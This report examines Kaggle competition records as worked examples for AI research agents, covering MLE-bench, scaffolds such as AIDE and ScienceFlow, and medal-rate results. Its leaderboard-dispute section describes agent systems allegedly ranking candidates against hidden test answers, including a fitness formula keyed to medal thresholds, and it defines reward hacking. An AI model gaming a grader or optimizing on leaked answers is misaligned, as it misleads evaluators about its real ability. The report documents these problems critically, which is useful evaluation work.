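# Kaggle competitions and leaderboards as worked examples for AI research agents, and whether safety research has an equivalent

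## What does a competition record contain?

Kaggle is a website that hosts machine learning contests. An organisation posts a problem and some data, entrants write programs to predict answers that the organisation has held back, and Kaggle ranks the entrants by how good their predictions are. Anthony Goldbloom and Ben Hamner founded the site in 2010, and Google bought it in 2017 (Bönisch and Losaria, 2025, *Kaggle Chronicles*). The competition record is the part of a contest that stays public online after it ends: the problem, the data, the scoring rule, the final ranking, and often the code and explanations of entrants who did well. A worked example is a task from the record together with one solution and its score.

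Students and professionals have used the record for years, and AI systems now learn from it too. A language model gets most of its knowledge in pretraining, when its developers train it to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents, including public code. An agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools, writing code, running it, reading the result and trying again. The scaffold is the program around the model that prompts it, runs its code and determines what it tries next. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) tested agents on 75 Kaggle contests, using one scaffold designed for such contests, which keeps a tree of candidate solutions to repair and extend, and several general-purpose scaffolds, which give the model a set of tools and leave the plan to it. Any test on old contests risks contamination, where a score is too high because the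 task or its solutions were in the model's training data, and leakage, where the hidden answers or the task's solutions reach the agent while it works.

Safety research aims to make AI systems behave as people intend and to limit the damage when they do not. It includes training models in ways that shape their behaviour (alignment), studying what their internal computations do (interpretability), testing them for dangerous abilities or deception (evaluations), monitoring and restricting models that may be untrustworthy (control), and defending against users who try to get round a model's refusals (robustness). Researchers would like agents to do some of this work, as they already do in machine learning engineering, so it is useful to know what engineering agents have had available to learn from and whether safety research has anything similar.

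### One contest, part by part

Jigsaw – Agile Community Rules Classification ran on Kaggle until October 2025. Jigsaw is a Google unit that works on online abuse, and the contest concerned Reddit, where each forum has its own rules. TheJoAI's *Jigsaw*, a summary of the contest page, lists $100,000 in prize money, including $35,000 for first place.

The description defines the task, which is to write a program that outputs the probability that a given comment breaks a given rule. The test data include rules that never appear in the training data, so a program that has only learned to spot advertising will fail.

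*Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the contest as an illustration and reports that the training data have only 2,029 rows. Each row holds a comment, a rule, the name of the forum, two example comments that break the rule, two that follow it, and a label (1 for a violation, 0 otherwise). In one row, somebody in a forum for the card game Hearthstone offers codes for four dollars and adds a payment link. The rule forbids advertising, and the label is 1.

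The grader is the code or procedure that turns a submission into a score. Here it computes a column-averaged AUC. AUC stands for "area under the curve", but there is an easier way to understand it. Take one comment that breaks the rule and one that does not, both at random. The AUC is the chance that the program gave the violating comment the higher probability:

AUC = (correctly ordered pairs + half of the tied pairs) ÷ (all pairs of one violating and one acceptable comment)

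Suppose that for one rule the program gives three violating comments 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two acceptable comments 0.5 and 0.2. Of the six pairs, only one is in the wrong order (0.4 against 0.5), so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. For a second rule the program gives every comment 0.7, so all pairs tie and the AUC is 0.5, the same as guessing. The contest score is the average over the rules, here about 0.67. Only the order of predictions within each rule affects the score, so even extreme overconfidence doesn't lower it, and predicting correctly that people break one rule more often than another doesn't raise it.

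Kaggle grades entries in two ways. In upload contests, entrants send in a file of predictions. In code contests, they send in a program, and Kaggle runs it on data the entrants have never seen. Kaggle has largely moved to code contests. Yao (2026), in *Stranded Credentials*, counted 26 upload contests and no code contests among those eligible for medals in 2016, and 3 upload contests and 24 code contests in 2024. A drawback of running entrants' programs is that between 11% and 22% of entries in code contests have ended without a score since May 2019, when Kaggle began executing code at submission. Jigsaw entrants had to submit a notebook that finished within 12 hours with no internet access.

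Kaggle keeps two rankings. During a contest, the public leaderboard shows each team's score on one part of the hidden test data. The private leaderboard, which Kaggle reveals after the deadline, uses data kept hidden until then and decides the final order. Kaggle often allows up to five submissions a day, so entrants can hill-climb by making small changes and keeping those that raise the public score. Some teams end up fitting the public leaderboard rather than the problem, so the private data serve as a held-out test, which the solver never sees and which is used only to check whether a gain is real. Clist collects standings from many contest sites. Its *Standings Jigsaw* (2025), a snapshot taken 39 days before the deadline, shows scores of 0.92 for 71st place, 0.86 for 711th and 0.54 for 1,377th, the last hardly better than guessing. Clist also has fields for each team's public rank, number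 of submissions, any medal and a link to the team's explanation.

Most shared code on Kaggle takes the form of notebooks, documents that mix runnable code with text. A basic Jigsaw solution is short, and Jin and colleagues print one that an agent wrote. It converts each comment, the rule and the four examples into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, measures how close the comment is to the rule and to each example, counts web links, and fits a simple statistical model to the results. Its validation method is instructive. It removes one rule from the training data, trains on the rest, measures the AUC on the missing rule, and repeats this for every rule. It does this because the real test also contains unfamiliar rules, so a random split of the rows would have given too high a score.

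Votes don't help readers find good notebooks. *On the Relation between Code Quality and Machine Learning Performance* (Mignard, Costiou and Etien, 2026) studied 265,363 contest notebooks and found that popularity gave no information about code quality or score.

Finally, a competition record contains writeups, in which teams explain after a contest what they did and why. *Jigsaw 15th Solution* (s.konishi, 2025), a set of slides for a meeting of Japanese Kaggle entrants, describes how a team of three combined seven models to score 0.93183 on the public leaderboard and 0.92657 on the private one. The best model scored 0.914 alone on the private data. The weakest, which involved no training, scored 0.877, but the team kept it because its mistakes differed from those of the others. Before averaging, the team replaced every model's probabilities with ranks, which doesn't change any model's own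 score because the metric depends only on order. Six of the seven models trained on the test file while the notebook was running, which was possible because each test row includes example comments already marked as breaking or respecting the rule. The seven running times add up to 700 minutes, against a limit of 720.

A reader could not learn any of this from the score alone. The slides also cover what did not work. Asking one model to predict compliance instead of violation raised its score by 0.002, but the same change had no effect on two other models, so the team suspects the gain was luck. People already use the record as a source of worked examples. The team adapted another of the seven models from a public notebook for an earlier contest, changing the model size and one training setting. It took 90 minutes to run and scored 0.907 on the private data.

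### Medals

Raw scores do not compare across contests, because each contest has its own metric. Medals do, roughly. Kaggle awards them by final rank, with cut-offs that depend on the number of teams. Chan and colleagues give the rules as they stood in 2024:

| Teams in the contest | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–99 | top 40% | top 20% | top 10% |
| 100–249 | top 40% | top 20% | top 10 |
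| 250–999 | top 100 | top 50 | top 10, plus 0.2% of teams |
| 1,000 or more | top 10% | top 5% | top 10, plus 0.2% of teams |

In a contest with 2,000 teams, gold goes to the first ten places plus one more for every 500 teams, which makes 14 gold medals. Silver extends to the top 5%, or 100th place, and bronze to the top 10%, or 200th place, so there are 86 silver medals and 100 bronze. Jigsaw was about this size. Clist lists an entrant in 2,131st place, so at least that many took part. The team with the seven models finished 15th, so it missed gold by one place unless there were at least 2,500 teams.

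Researchers can use the same cut-offs to compare an agent with human competitors. The agent's medal rate is the share of competitions in which its score would have earned at least a bronze.

### The size of the record

Kaggle publishes an archive of its competitions and updates it daily. Meta Kaggle contains tables of competitions, teams, submissions and scores, and Meta Kaggle Code contains the source of public notebooks. *Code4ML* (Drozdova, 2023), a collection built from Kaggle's public material, links a notebook's identifier to its score and contest, and the contest to its description, data and metric. Its contests use 92 different metrics.

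The latest count, by Yao, uses a copy of the archive dated 29 July 2026, which contains 11,930 competitions and 18.7 million submissions. Only 460 of the competitions could award medals. The rest are mostly Community Competitions, which any user can set up and which Kaggle vets less strictly. Chan and colleagues found a similar split in May 2024, when the archive listed 5,673 completed competitions, of which 586 were not community competitions. Both counts put the number of carefully vetted competitions in the hundreds, but the lower figure in 2026 does not show a decline, because some competitions that Kaggle runs itself give no medals.

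Notebooks are far more numerous. Bönisch and Losaria counted about 5.9 million in Meta Kaggle Code in mid-2025, dating back to 2015 and taking up some 300 gigabytes. By 30 January 2026 there were 8 million, according to Mignard and colleagues, who could link 414,129 of them, about one in twenty, to a competition submission. The others include exercises, data exploration and tutorials, and have no contest score. Some scored notebooks contain only a few lines that load predictions computed elsewhere, so other people can't see the code that earned the score. Mignard and colleagues dropped every notebook with fewer than 30 lines for this reason. Popular contests still leave many notebooks to study. *Automated Modernization of Machine Learning Engineering Notebooks for Reproducibility* (2026) draws on 51,743 notebooks from 75 contests, an average of nearly 700 each.

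A competition record often lacks the answers to the test, because Kaggle keeps them private after the contest ends. Without them, nobody outside Kaggle can regrade a solution exactly as Kaggle did. Chan and colleagues worked around this by taking a new test set from the public training data, usually a tenth of it, and writing their own graders from the contest descriptions.

### Other public records

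Until 2025 the best-known index of machine learning results was Papers with Code, a free site owned by Meta. It linked research papers to their code and kept a leaderboard for each combination of task, data set and metric. Coursera says it held more than 18,000 papers and 1,500 leaderboards. *Papers with Code, retired* (2026) reports that Meta closed the site in July 2025 and that its address now leads to a list of trending papers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data sets. Codesota, which published the report, offers itself as a successor to the site. The site's data are still public. In June 2026 Niels Rogge of Hugging Face said he was rebuilding the site, using AI agents to extract results from papers and checking the results alone.

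Unlike Kaggle, Papers with Code stored scores and links but not the code, which was hosted elsewhere if the researchers had released it. The scores were generally those researchers had reported in their own papers, and no referee ran the programs on hidden data.

Research conferences also hold contests. The KDD Cup, attached to a data mining conference, began in 1997, and NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, has a competition track each year. Organisers of the 2025 competitions could publish an analysis afterwards, either as a peer-reviewed paper in the next year's track on data sets and benchmarks or in a volume of competition proceedings (NeurIPS, 2025). An article about the contest therefore reliably survives, but whether the winners' code does depends on the rules each organiser sets. Conference contests have yielded few tasks for agents so far. Jin and colleagues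 note that MLRC-Bench, a test for agents drawn from these contests, has only seven.

GPU Mode, an online community of graphics-processor programmers, runs code-speed contests in which everyone programs the same computation, such as a matrix multiplication, and the fastest correct program wins. The grader compares each program's output with a reference program's and then times it, so the contest needs no secret answers. The organisers have released submitted programs from finished contests as open data, which makes this record small in scope but unusually complete.

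### Donoho's argument and a four-part test

The Stanford statistician David Donoho has made the best-known case that arrangements like these drive progress in machine learning. His *50 Years of Data Science* (2017) describes the "common task framework", a term he took from the linguist Mark Liberman. Competitors all work on the same prediction problem with public training data, and a referee scores their programs on test data that none of them can see. Liberman traced the approach to DARPA, the American military research agency. DARPA began to fund speech and language research this way in the 1980s, after funders had long struggled to tell real advances from good demonstrations.

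Donoho's *Data Science at the Singularity* (2024) widened the argument to three practices: sharing data, sharing code and competing on a common scored challenge. Once all three take almost no effort, a researcher can download the best existing solution, run it, change one thing and learn within hours whether the score went up. Donoho calls this frictionless reproducibility, and he thinks it explains the field's sudden speed better than talk of an approaching superintelligence does.

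If competitors share data and a score but no code, they learn that a better result is possible but have to rediscover how to get it. They can repeat each other's work if they share data and code, but without a score they have no agreed way to tell whether a change improved it. The ImageNet image recognition contest had all three. In 2012 the winning neural network had an error rate of about 15%, against 26% for the runner-up. Its developers released the code, and a year later most entrants were using networks of the same kind.

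Donoho's evidence is historical, and chips became much faster and data sets much larger in the same years, so we can't tell how much shared code sped up progress in the 2010s. The mechanism is still plausible, and it fits agents at least as well as people, since agents work by running something, reading the result and trying again.

Donoho's practices, with a human ranking added, give a test of whether a field has a record of this kind:

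1. A defined task. The inputs are fixed, and so is what counts as an answer.
2. A trusted grader. The same procedure scores everyone, and raising the score takes real success at the task. Raising it in some other way is called reward hacking. A research problem is outcome-gradable if a procedure can measure success automatically from the result.
3. Ranked human results. An AUC of 0.92 means little until one knows how many people reached it.
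4. Published solutions. Others can read the code or the explanation behind a known score.

| Record | Defined task | Trusted grader | Ranked human results | Published solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle, vetted contests | yes | yes, on hidden answers | yes | often |
| Papers with Code, until 2025 | yes | no, mostly self-reported scores | yes, by paper | links only |
| NeurIPS contests | yes | usually | yes | an analysis; code varies |
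| GPU Mode | yes | yes, correctness check and timing | yes | yes, where released |

Even on Kaggle, far fewer contests qualify if the fourth condition is read strictly. Jin and colleagues searched its archive for contests launched since 2020 that use Python, offer their data for download, and have a public gold-medal notebook that needs no outside data sets. They found 191. They then removed contests that involve no model training, contests without a writeup from a gold-medal team, and some that did not suit their experiment, which left 160. One contest dropped out because its data went offline after they began collecting.

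## How well do AI agents do in Kaggle competitions?

The usual test is MLE-bench, and scores on it have risen quickly. The best system in October 2024 earned a medal in 16.9% of its Kaggle competitions, and a system published in August 2026 earned one in 70.2%. Some scores may be unreliable, because developers have accused one another of letting agents see the hidden answers.

Chan and colleagues at OpenAI announced MLE-bench on 10 October 2024. The company wanted to know how close models were to speeding up AI research on their own. It still listed MLE-bench among its tests of AI self-improvement in the April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5, which reports how OpenAI tested that model.

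### How MLE-bench works

Chan and colleagues set aside the Community Competitions and screened the other 586 by hand. They rejected competitions that didn't resemble current engineering work, and those whose grading or data they could not recreate. This left 75, plus seven for developers to practise on. Together, the 75 had offered $1.9 million in prizes.

MLE-bench sorts its contests by how long an experienced engineer would need to write a sensible solution, not counting the time to train models. The low tier has 22 contests that need under two hours, the medium tier has 38 that need two to ten, and the high tier has 15 that need more than ten. Many developers run only the low tier, known as MLE-bench Lite, because the full set is expensive. One pass through all 75 contests can take 1,800 hours on a GPU, the type of chip used to train most models.

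Each task comes with the contest description, the data, a grading program and a copy of the private leaderboard. To check that a rebuilt test set was about as hard as the original, the team scored Kaggle's example submission on both. The grader finds where the agent's score would have placed on the private leaderboard and awards the matching medal, even if the original contest gave none. Winning a medal in every task would be extraordinary for a person, since only nine people had won medals in 75 or more contests when the team checked.

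In the standard set-up, an agent has 24 hours per contest and one Nvidia A10, a mid-range GPU. Human entrants often have weeks or months, and they can see their public score several times a day. The agent gets no score, only a tool that checks whether its submission file is valid. But it can use methods and pretrained models that didn't exist when people entered the contest.

The rules forbid an agent from looking up solutions online. It must also train a model to make the predictions, rather than write in answers that its language model remembers. Software compares each submission with the top 50 notebooks for that contest, and the team disqualifies any that is more than 60% similar to one of them. This check makes copied code fairly easy to catch, but it is less reliable for borrowed strategies.

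### AIDE's tree search

The 16.9% came from OpenAI's o1-preview model running in AIDE, a scaffold that the company Weco AI designed for Kaggle contests. AIDE treats each complete program as a node in a tree and works roughly as follows:

1. It gives the model the contest description and asks for a complete program, which must train a model, make predictions and measure its own score on validation data, a portion of the training data set aside for this purpose. AIDE collects several separate drafts.
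2. It runs each program and records the validation score or the error message.
3. It picks a program to work on. This is either one that crashed, which the model must repair, or the best-scoring one so far, which the model must improve.
4. It adds the new program to the tree as a child of the old one and keeps both.
5. It repeats the last three steps until time runs out or the tree reaches 500 nodes, then submits the program with the best validation score.

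Suppose two drafts score 0.80 and 0.84 and a third crashes. AIDE tries to improve the second but gets 0.83, so it goes back to the 0.84 program and tries a different change, which gives 0.86. It then repairs the crashed draft, which scores 0.87, and builds on that instead. A bad change wastes only one step, and a branch that looked unpromising can still lead to the best program.

Much of AIDE's advantage came from working for longer. With the same model, GPT-4o, it earned medals in 8.7% of contests, against 4.4% for OpenHands and 0.8% for MLAB, two general-purpose scaffolds. OpenHands and MLAB often stopped early, sometimes within minutes, although their instructions said to use the full 24 hours, while AIDE kept prompting the model for improvements. With 100 hours instead of 24, GPT-4o in AIDE earned medals in 11.8% of contests. Its medal count sometimes fell during the longer run because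 a program with a better validation score could do worse on the hidden test.

Chan and colleagues also measured what happens when an agent gets several independent attempts. If it makes n attempts at a contest and c of them earn medals, the chance that a random selection of k attempts includes at least one medal is:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. An agent that wins a medal in 4 of 16 attempts has a 25% chance of a medal with one attempt and a 96% chance with eight. Averaged over all the contests, o1-preview's medal rate rose from 16.9% with one attempt to 34.1% with eight. But the second figure counts a success if any of the eight attempts would have won a medal. Winning it in practice requires knowing which attempt to submit, which can only be determined reliably from the hidden answers.

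### The rise since 2024

The table follows the medal rate on all 75 contests.

| Date | System | Language model | Medal rate | Hours per contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | AIDE | o1-preview | 16.9% | 24 |
| May 2025 | AIRA-dojo | o3 | 31.6% | 24 |
| December 2025 | ML-Master 2.0 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 56.4% | 24 |
| February 2026 | MLEvolve | Gemini 3 Pro | 61.3% | 12 |
| August 2026 | ScienceFlow | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 70.2% | 24 |

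The last row comes from *ScienceFlow* (2026), a paper by a team at Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab. The paper also collects earlier results, the highest of which was 65.3%, for MLEvolve with the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Better models and better scaffolds both raised scores. The scaffold R&D-Agent scored 22.4% with o1-preview, about five points more than AIDE with the same model. It scored 35.1% with GPT-5, even though those runs had half as much time.

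ScienceFlow, like AIDE, can return to earlier work, but it saves the entire working folder, including trained models and intermediate results. At each pause, the language model decides whether to continue from the current folder or a saved one, and whether to keep the same approach or change it. A separate controller allocates GPUs and stops jobs that aren't making progress. On the 22 easier contests, the full system earned medals in 80.3% of runs, compared with 66.7% without the ability to return to earlier work and 69.7% without the controller.

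In one contest the agent had to tell icebergs from ships in satellite radar images. Entries were scored by log loss, which penalises confident mistakes, and lower scores are better. One of three 24-hour runs cut its validation loss from 0.110 to 0.060, partly by fitting a different kind of model to image features it had saved earlier. The three runs averaged 0.135 on the hidden test, more than twice that run's final validation loss. The agent had probably overfitted its validation data to some extent, but all three runs still won medals.

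Scores on the easy tier may be close to their limit, since several quite different systems, including ScienceFlow, have scored exactly 80.3%. ScienceFlow never won a medal in four of the tier's 22 contests, and the benchmark's maintainers have acknowledged problems with two of those. One has a faulty example submission, and in the other the top and median human scores are almost the same. ScienceFlow's largest gain was in the medium tier, where it scored 74.6%, compared with 64.0% for the best earlier systems. In the high tier it scored 44.4%, slightly below the earlier best.

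Small differences between systems mean little, especially when researchers count only gold medals or use few contests. One experiment in *MLE-World* (2026) compared ways of steering an agent's search, and a single contest supplied 17 of the 31 golds. Plain AIDE won gold twice as often as a variant called Fusion (11.8% against 5.9%). But Fusion produced a valid submission far more often, and its average position on the human leaderboard was 10.4 percentile points higher. Scores on the full benchmark are steadier because three runs of 75 contests give 225 results. ScienceFlow's lead of 4.9 points over the earlier record is about 11 more medals across those 225 results.

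*Praxist* (Li, Murtadha and colleagues, 2026) reported a still higher figure the same month, with medals in 60 of the 75 contests (80.0%), including 49 golds. Praxist runs groups of agents in rounds and passes on what each round has learned, including the failures. Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, which the team ran with the Opus 4.8 model, won 55 medals (73.3%), including 34 golds. Its model use cost $38,370, compared with $3,054 for Praxist.

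The 80.0% isn't comparable with the results in the table above. For each contest, Li and colleagues report the attempt with the best official score, after excluding attempts that failed their integrity checks, so their selection relies on the hidden answers, much as pass@k does. They ran the set only once, with up to eight experiments at a time on H100 chips, which are much faster than an A10. They advise against comparing their results with the public leaderboard. The Claude Code result is still striking, because general-purpose scaffolds earned almost no medals in 2024 and now one with a strong model earns them in most contests.

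### The dispute over the leaderboard

Developers run their own agents on MLE-bench, grade the results with OpenAI's code and submit the reports to the leaderboard through GitHub. Because they do the grading, they have the answers on their own machines while their agents are working. A scaffold that runs the real grader on every candidate solution and keeps the best one is optimizing directly on the test set.

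The argument began in February 2026, when a developer posting as hundredwz (2026) submitted a medal rate of 62.7% for LoongFlow, Baidu's open-source system, in *Add LoongFlow MLE-Bench Results (Open Source)*. GitHub user AtrixTang read the code and objected that LoongFlow scored each new program against the test answers and used the scores to choose which programs to develop further. AtrixTang called this "search efficiency over a leaked answer key" and wanted a separate leaderboard for such systems. LoongFlow's developers did not reply in that discussion, though AtrixTang said they had acknowledged the practice earlier. Another user, JunnHuo, pointed out that nobody could check entries whose code was secret. Joe Needham, who maintains the benchmark, replied that OpenAI did not require source code but did show which entries had published it. He accepted the submission.

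OpenAI later moved LoongFlow to a separate table together with Disarray, which had the highest score at 77.8%. Disarray's developers had reported using test-set feedback, but they had published no code, so outsiders could not tell how much it helped. Disarray's lead was largest in the high tier, where it scored 71.1% and no system in the main table exceeded 46.7%. Test-set feedback may explain that gap, but Disarray also combined models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which could account for some of it.

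The separation drew a second complaint, from a contributor who had gone through the published code and reports of as many entries as possible. This contributor alleged that at least two systems still in the main table also used test results. One was Famou-Agent, whose best entry was then in first place with 64.4%. According to the contributor, its public code ranked candidate programs with this formula:

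fitness = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s)) + b

Here s is the score on the hidden test (with its sign reversed if lower scores are better), and b is 0 for no medal, 1 for bronze, 2 for silver and 3 for gold. The first term always lies between 0 and 1, so any program that had won a medal would outrank every program that had not, and the search would be directly optimizing to reach the medal thresholds.

Famou-Agent's team had said that their system used feedback only from separate validation data. The contributor replied that the public code had no way to score on validation data, and that the team had emptied the repository in March. This evidence isn't proof because, as another developer noted, the code was for the first version of the agent and the 64.4% came from the second.

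The other system, KAPSO, from the company Leeroo, scored 50.7%. It graded every submission on the test and stopped once it had a medal, which its developers had openly described in their paper. Stopping at a medal gives an agent much less information than seeing its full score would, but it still keeps the agent from replacing a medal-winning program with a worse one.

The same contributor listed other differences that made the scores hard to compare. Some agents had one older V100 chip, and others had two H100s with up to seven times the computing power. Time limits ran from 12 to 36 hours. Some systems searched the web during a contest and could find winning solutions, while others came with a prepared store of advice on which models to use. Only 15 of the 28 main entries had enough public code for a full check. The contributor wanted one table with a column for each difference, so that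 developers would no longer be at a disadvantage for disclosing their methods.

In 2024, GPT-4o did about as well with no GPU as with one or two, and Chan and colleagues found no sign in the logs they read that it had tried to use the second. Hardware seems to matter more now. *ScienceFlow* estimates that its agent's medal rate would be 63.6% with one GPU instead of two. The estimate is based on records of which competitions used both GPUs, and an agent limited to one from the start might have found another way to win some of the medals in those competitions.

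An agent's earlier work can matter even more. *Why Solve It Twice?* (2026) describes HASTE, a system that stores skills as it works. HASTE won medals in 40.9% of the 22 easier contests when it started with no stored skills, and in 77.3% after several rounds of accumulating them.

Cobra Agent, from the company Dalpha, raised a different suspicion. Its developer, BenMyoung, submitted scores in *Add DALPHA MLE-Bench Results* that would have put it in first place. A user called pjwb-hue noticed that it had won medals in AI4Code, a contest to put the shuffled text cells of a notebook back in order. Cobra scored between 0.855 and 0.861, above the bronze threshold of 0.853, while no other agent had scored above 0.836. After Dalpha released some of the code, pjwb-hue listed six design choices that matched the winning solution from 2022, including how it split the data. The user added that a model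 trained on public Kaggle pages could have reproduced all six without any wrongdoing.

Another user found that Cobra's tool for checking files ran the full grader, which prints the score and the medal thresholds. BenMyoung replied that the agent saw only whether the file was valid, and that it never searched the web. Dalpha did not release logs that could confirm this. A high AI4Code score proves little by itself, since Claude Code with Opus 4.8 later scored 0.861 in Li and colleagues' tests. Models may have improved enough to find a good design themselves, or both may have learned the winning design in training. Chan and colleagues found no sign that GPT-4o's familiarity with contests raised its scores, but their result does not cover later models.

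OpenAI stopped accepting new leaderboard entries on 24 April 2026, and Jin and colleagues describe the pause as a response to concerns about fairness and leakage. Developers have continued to post results. In May, a developer called warlockee reported that the agent Orze had won medals in 20 of the 22 Lite contests (*Add Orze MLE-bench Lite results (90.91%, #1 on Lite)*, 2026), and signed a new statement that it had received no signals from the test. However, the 22 contests include Spaceship Titanic, which isn't on the official Lite list and where Orze won gold, in place of New York taxi fares, which is on the list and where Orze won no medal. On the official list, Orze has 19 medals, or 86.4%, from a single run.

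The maintainers acknowledge that the data for four of the 75 tasks also reveal test answers. The simplest leak is in a contest to predict which requests for free pizza on Reddit succeeded. The data include the username of the person who gave the pizza, if known, which shows that the request succeeded. The other three leaks are in files for contests on hand gestures, kidney images and smartphone positions.

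These leaks don't explain the high scores, at least for ScienceFlow. It won a medal in at least one of its three runs in 54 of the 75 contests (72.0%), or 51 of 71 (71.8%) without the four leaky contests. In the pizza contest it scored an AUC of 0.77, so it evidently didn't use the username, which would have given a perfect score.

Test-set feedback can't explain the whole rise either. MLEvolve reached 61.3% in half the standard time, and the contributor who criticised the other systems found no test-set feedback in its published code. However, MLEvolve did come with a prepared store of advice about models. There is therefore good evidence that scores have risen above 60%, but we can't tell from the scores how much of the rise comes from skill at new problems and how much from knowledge of old ones.

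### Contests that are still running

Testing agents in ongoing competitions avoids most of these problems. A model can't have memorised a winning solution that doesn't exist yet, and a scaffold can't search against the private test data because Kaggle holds the answers.

*CoMind* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent of the same name that the team entered in eight ongoing contests. Human entrants learn a lot from each other's notebooks and discussions, and CoMind does the same. The team first built a practice environment, MLE-Live, which adds 12,951 discussions and 15,733 notebooks to the 75 MLE-bench contests. It includes only material posted before each contest's deadline, so the agent gets no information that entrants couldn't have had at the time.

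CoMind divides the work among several copies of a language model. One copy selects promising notebooks and data sets, another rates them from 0 to 10 for novelty, feasibility, effectiveness and efficiency, and a third proposes new ideas and chooses the best. Up to four others then write and run programs in parallel, while a separate evaluator keeps the validation answers from them. Successful programs go into a shared pool that the next round can build on.

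With OpenAI's small o4-mini model, CoMind earned medals in 36.0% of the MLE-bench contests. Neo, the best earlier system in the comparison, earned them in 34.2%, or about one contest fewer. In the live contests, the team submitted CoMind's predictions directly to Kaggle. The last column of this table shows which medal, if any, each of CoMind's positions would earn under the rules in the previous section, whether or not the contest awarded medals.

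| Live contest | Position | Teams | Top | Medal range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground S5E9 | 4 | 1,966 | 0.2% | gold |
| China Real Estate | 43 | 437 | 9.8% | silver |
| Diamond Price | 8 | 67 | 11.9% | silver |
| MABe Behavior | 3 | 51 | 5.9% | gold |
| ARIEL 2025 | 90 | 827 | 10.9% | bronze |
| DIG4BIO Raman TL | 22 | 167 | 13.2% | silver |
| Impostor Hunt | 26 | 1,037 | 2.5% | silver |
| RSNA Aneurysm | 35 | 788 | 4.4% | silver |

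On average CoMind beat 92.6% of the human entrants, and all eight positions fall within medal range. These results aren't directly comparable with its 36.0% on the old contests in MLE-bench, which uses final private rankings, after everybody has submitted their best work. The live positions come from contests that were still open, so other teams had time to improve and the private results were unknown. Two of these contests had fewer than 70 teams. Many Kaggle entrants are casual, and anybody can get a respectable position by submitting a copy of a good public notebook.

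The live results show that an agent with a small 2025 model could compete on problems whose solutions nobody had yet published. But CoMind started from notebooks that human entrants had written for the same contests, so the results don't show that it could have competed without them.

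## How do past solutions reach an agent?

CoMind read other entrants' notebooks while each contest was running. Most agents get past solutions in other ways. The language model may have learned from them in pretraining, the agent may find them with a search engine, or its developers may have given it a library of them. Developers can also let a model attempt many old contests and reward it for high scores, which in principle doesn't require anyone else's solutions.

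### Pretraining

Companies rarely disclose what their leading models trained on, so the best evidence comes from open collections of code, such as StarCoderData. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on a language model trained partly on this collection, lists its contents as 783 GB of code, 54 GB of discussions of software problems, 32 GB of records of code changes and 13 GB of Jupyter notebooks, the usual notebook format on Kaggle. Notebooks are about 1.5% of the total. They all come from GitHub, so the collection includes a Kaggle solution only if someone also posted it there.

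A newer collection, The Stack v2, includes notebooks from Kaggle itself, according to *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* (2025). *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) describes how its developers cut it down to a training set of about 3 TB, or more than 900 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Kaggle's public notebooks totaled about 300 GB in mid-2025, so they make up at most about a tenth of that training set. Their share is probably far smaller, because Kaggle had fewer notebooks in early 2024 and the developers filtered their data heavily.

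A model trained on these notebooks tends to write the code that often appears in a given context, but it doesn't keep the notebooks as files it can look up. Training therefore favours common methods over the best ones, and most public notebooks have no contest score to show how well their methods worked.

### Searching the web during a contest

A team at Google Cloud saw this bias towards common methods in practice. For a contest on spotting toxic comments, language models suggested logistic regression, a simple statistical method that is a poor choice for the task. In image contests, AIDE mostly chose ResNet, a neural network from 2015. Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *MLE-STAR*, describe an agent that searches the web for better models before it writes anything. It works as follows:

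1. It uses Google Search to find four models that suit the task, with example code for each. It needs the code because the language model may not know how to use a recent model.
2. It writes and runs a program with each model and ranks the programs by validation score.
3. It starts with the best program and adds the others in order, averaging their predictions, until the score stops improving.
4. It runs an ablation study, which changes or disables one part of the program at a time and measures the effect on the score.
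5. It picks the part that matters most, tries four ways of rewriting it, and keeps the best if the score improves.
6. It repeats the ablation and the rewriting four times, with instructions to favour parts it hasn't worked on yet.
7. It makes two complete solutions like this in parallel and spends five rounds looking for a good way to combine them.

Nam and colleagues illustrate the ablation step with Spaceship Titanic, a practice contest. The agent's program had a validation accuracy of 0.820. Accuracy fell to 0.810 when the program stopped scaling its numerical inputs to a common range, and to 0.789 when it stopped converting categories into numerical columns. Accuracy didn't change when it stopped filling in missing values. The agent therefore has good reason to work next on how the program converts categories, and to leave the missing values alone.

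With Gemini 2.5 Pro, MLE-STAR won medals in 63.6% of its attempts at the 22 contests in MLE-bench Lite. That was a strong result in 2025, though several systems have since passed 80%. Nam and colleagues compare MLE-STAR's 63.6% with AIDE's 25.8%, but AIDE used an older model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. With that model, MLE-STAR scored 43.9%, so the better scaffold accounts for about 18 points of the difference and the better model for about 20. MLE-STAR's elaborate step for combining solutions added little. It scored 37.9% without that step, and simply averaging the two solutions' predictions also gave 43.9%, although with fewer gold medals.

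The experiments don't show how much of the gain came from search, because every version of the agent used search. The most direct evidence is from image classification contests, where MLE-STAR mostly chose newer networks than ResNet and won medals in 37% of attempts, compared with 26% for AIDE. Targeted rewriting may also have contributed to the difference.

In one Spaceship Titanic run, MLE-STAR's language model built an input from the column it was supposed to predict. Validation accuracy rose from 0.819 to 0.868, but test accuracy fell from 0.803 to 0.734, because the test data don't include that column. MLE-STAR now has a separate step that checks each program for such errors before it runs.

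An agent with a search engine could find the winners' writeups for the contest it is trying to solve, which MLE-bench forbids. To test for copying, Nam and colleagues paired MLE-STAR's final programs with 25 popular discussion posts from seven of the contests. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro whether each program simply copied the post, and it judged all 75 pairs sufficiently different. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but not against borrowing strategies.

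### Stored knowledge

Developers can avoid open-ended searching by collecting useful material in advance. Guo, Deng and colleagues (2024) built an early example, *DS-Agent*, from Kaggle solutions. It uses case-based reasoning, an old AI method that solves a new problem by finding a similar past one and adapting its solution.

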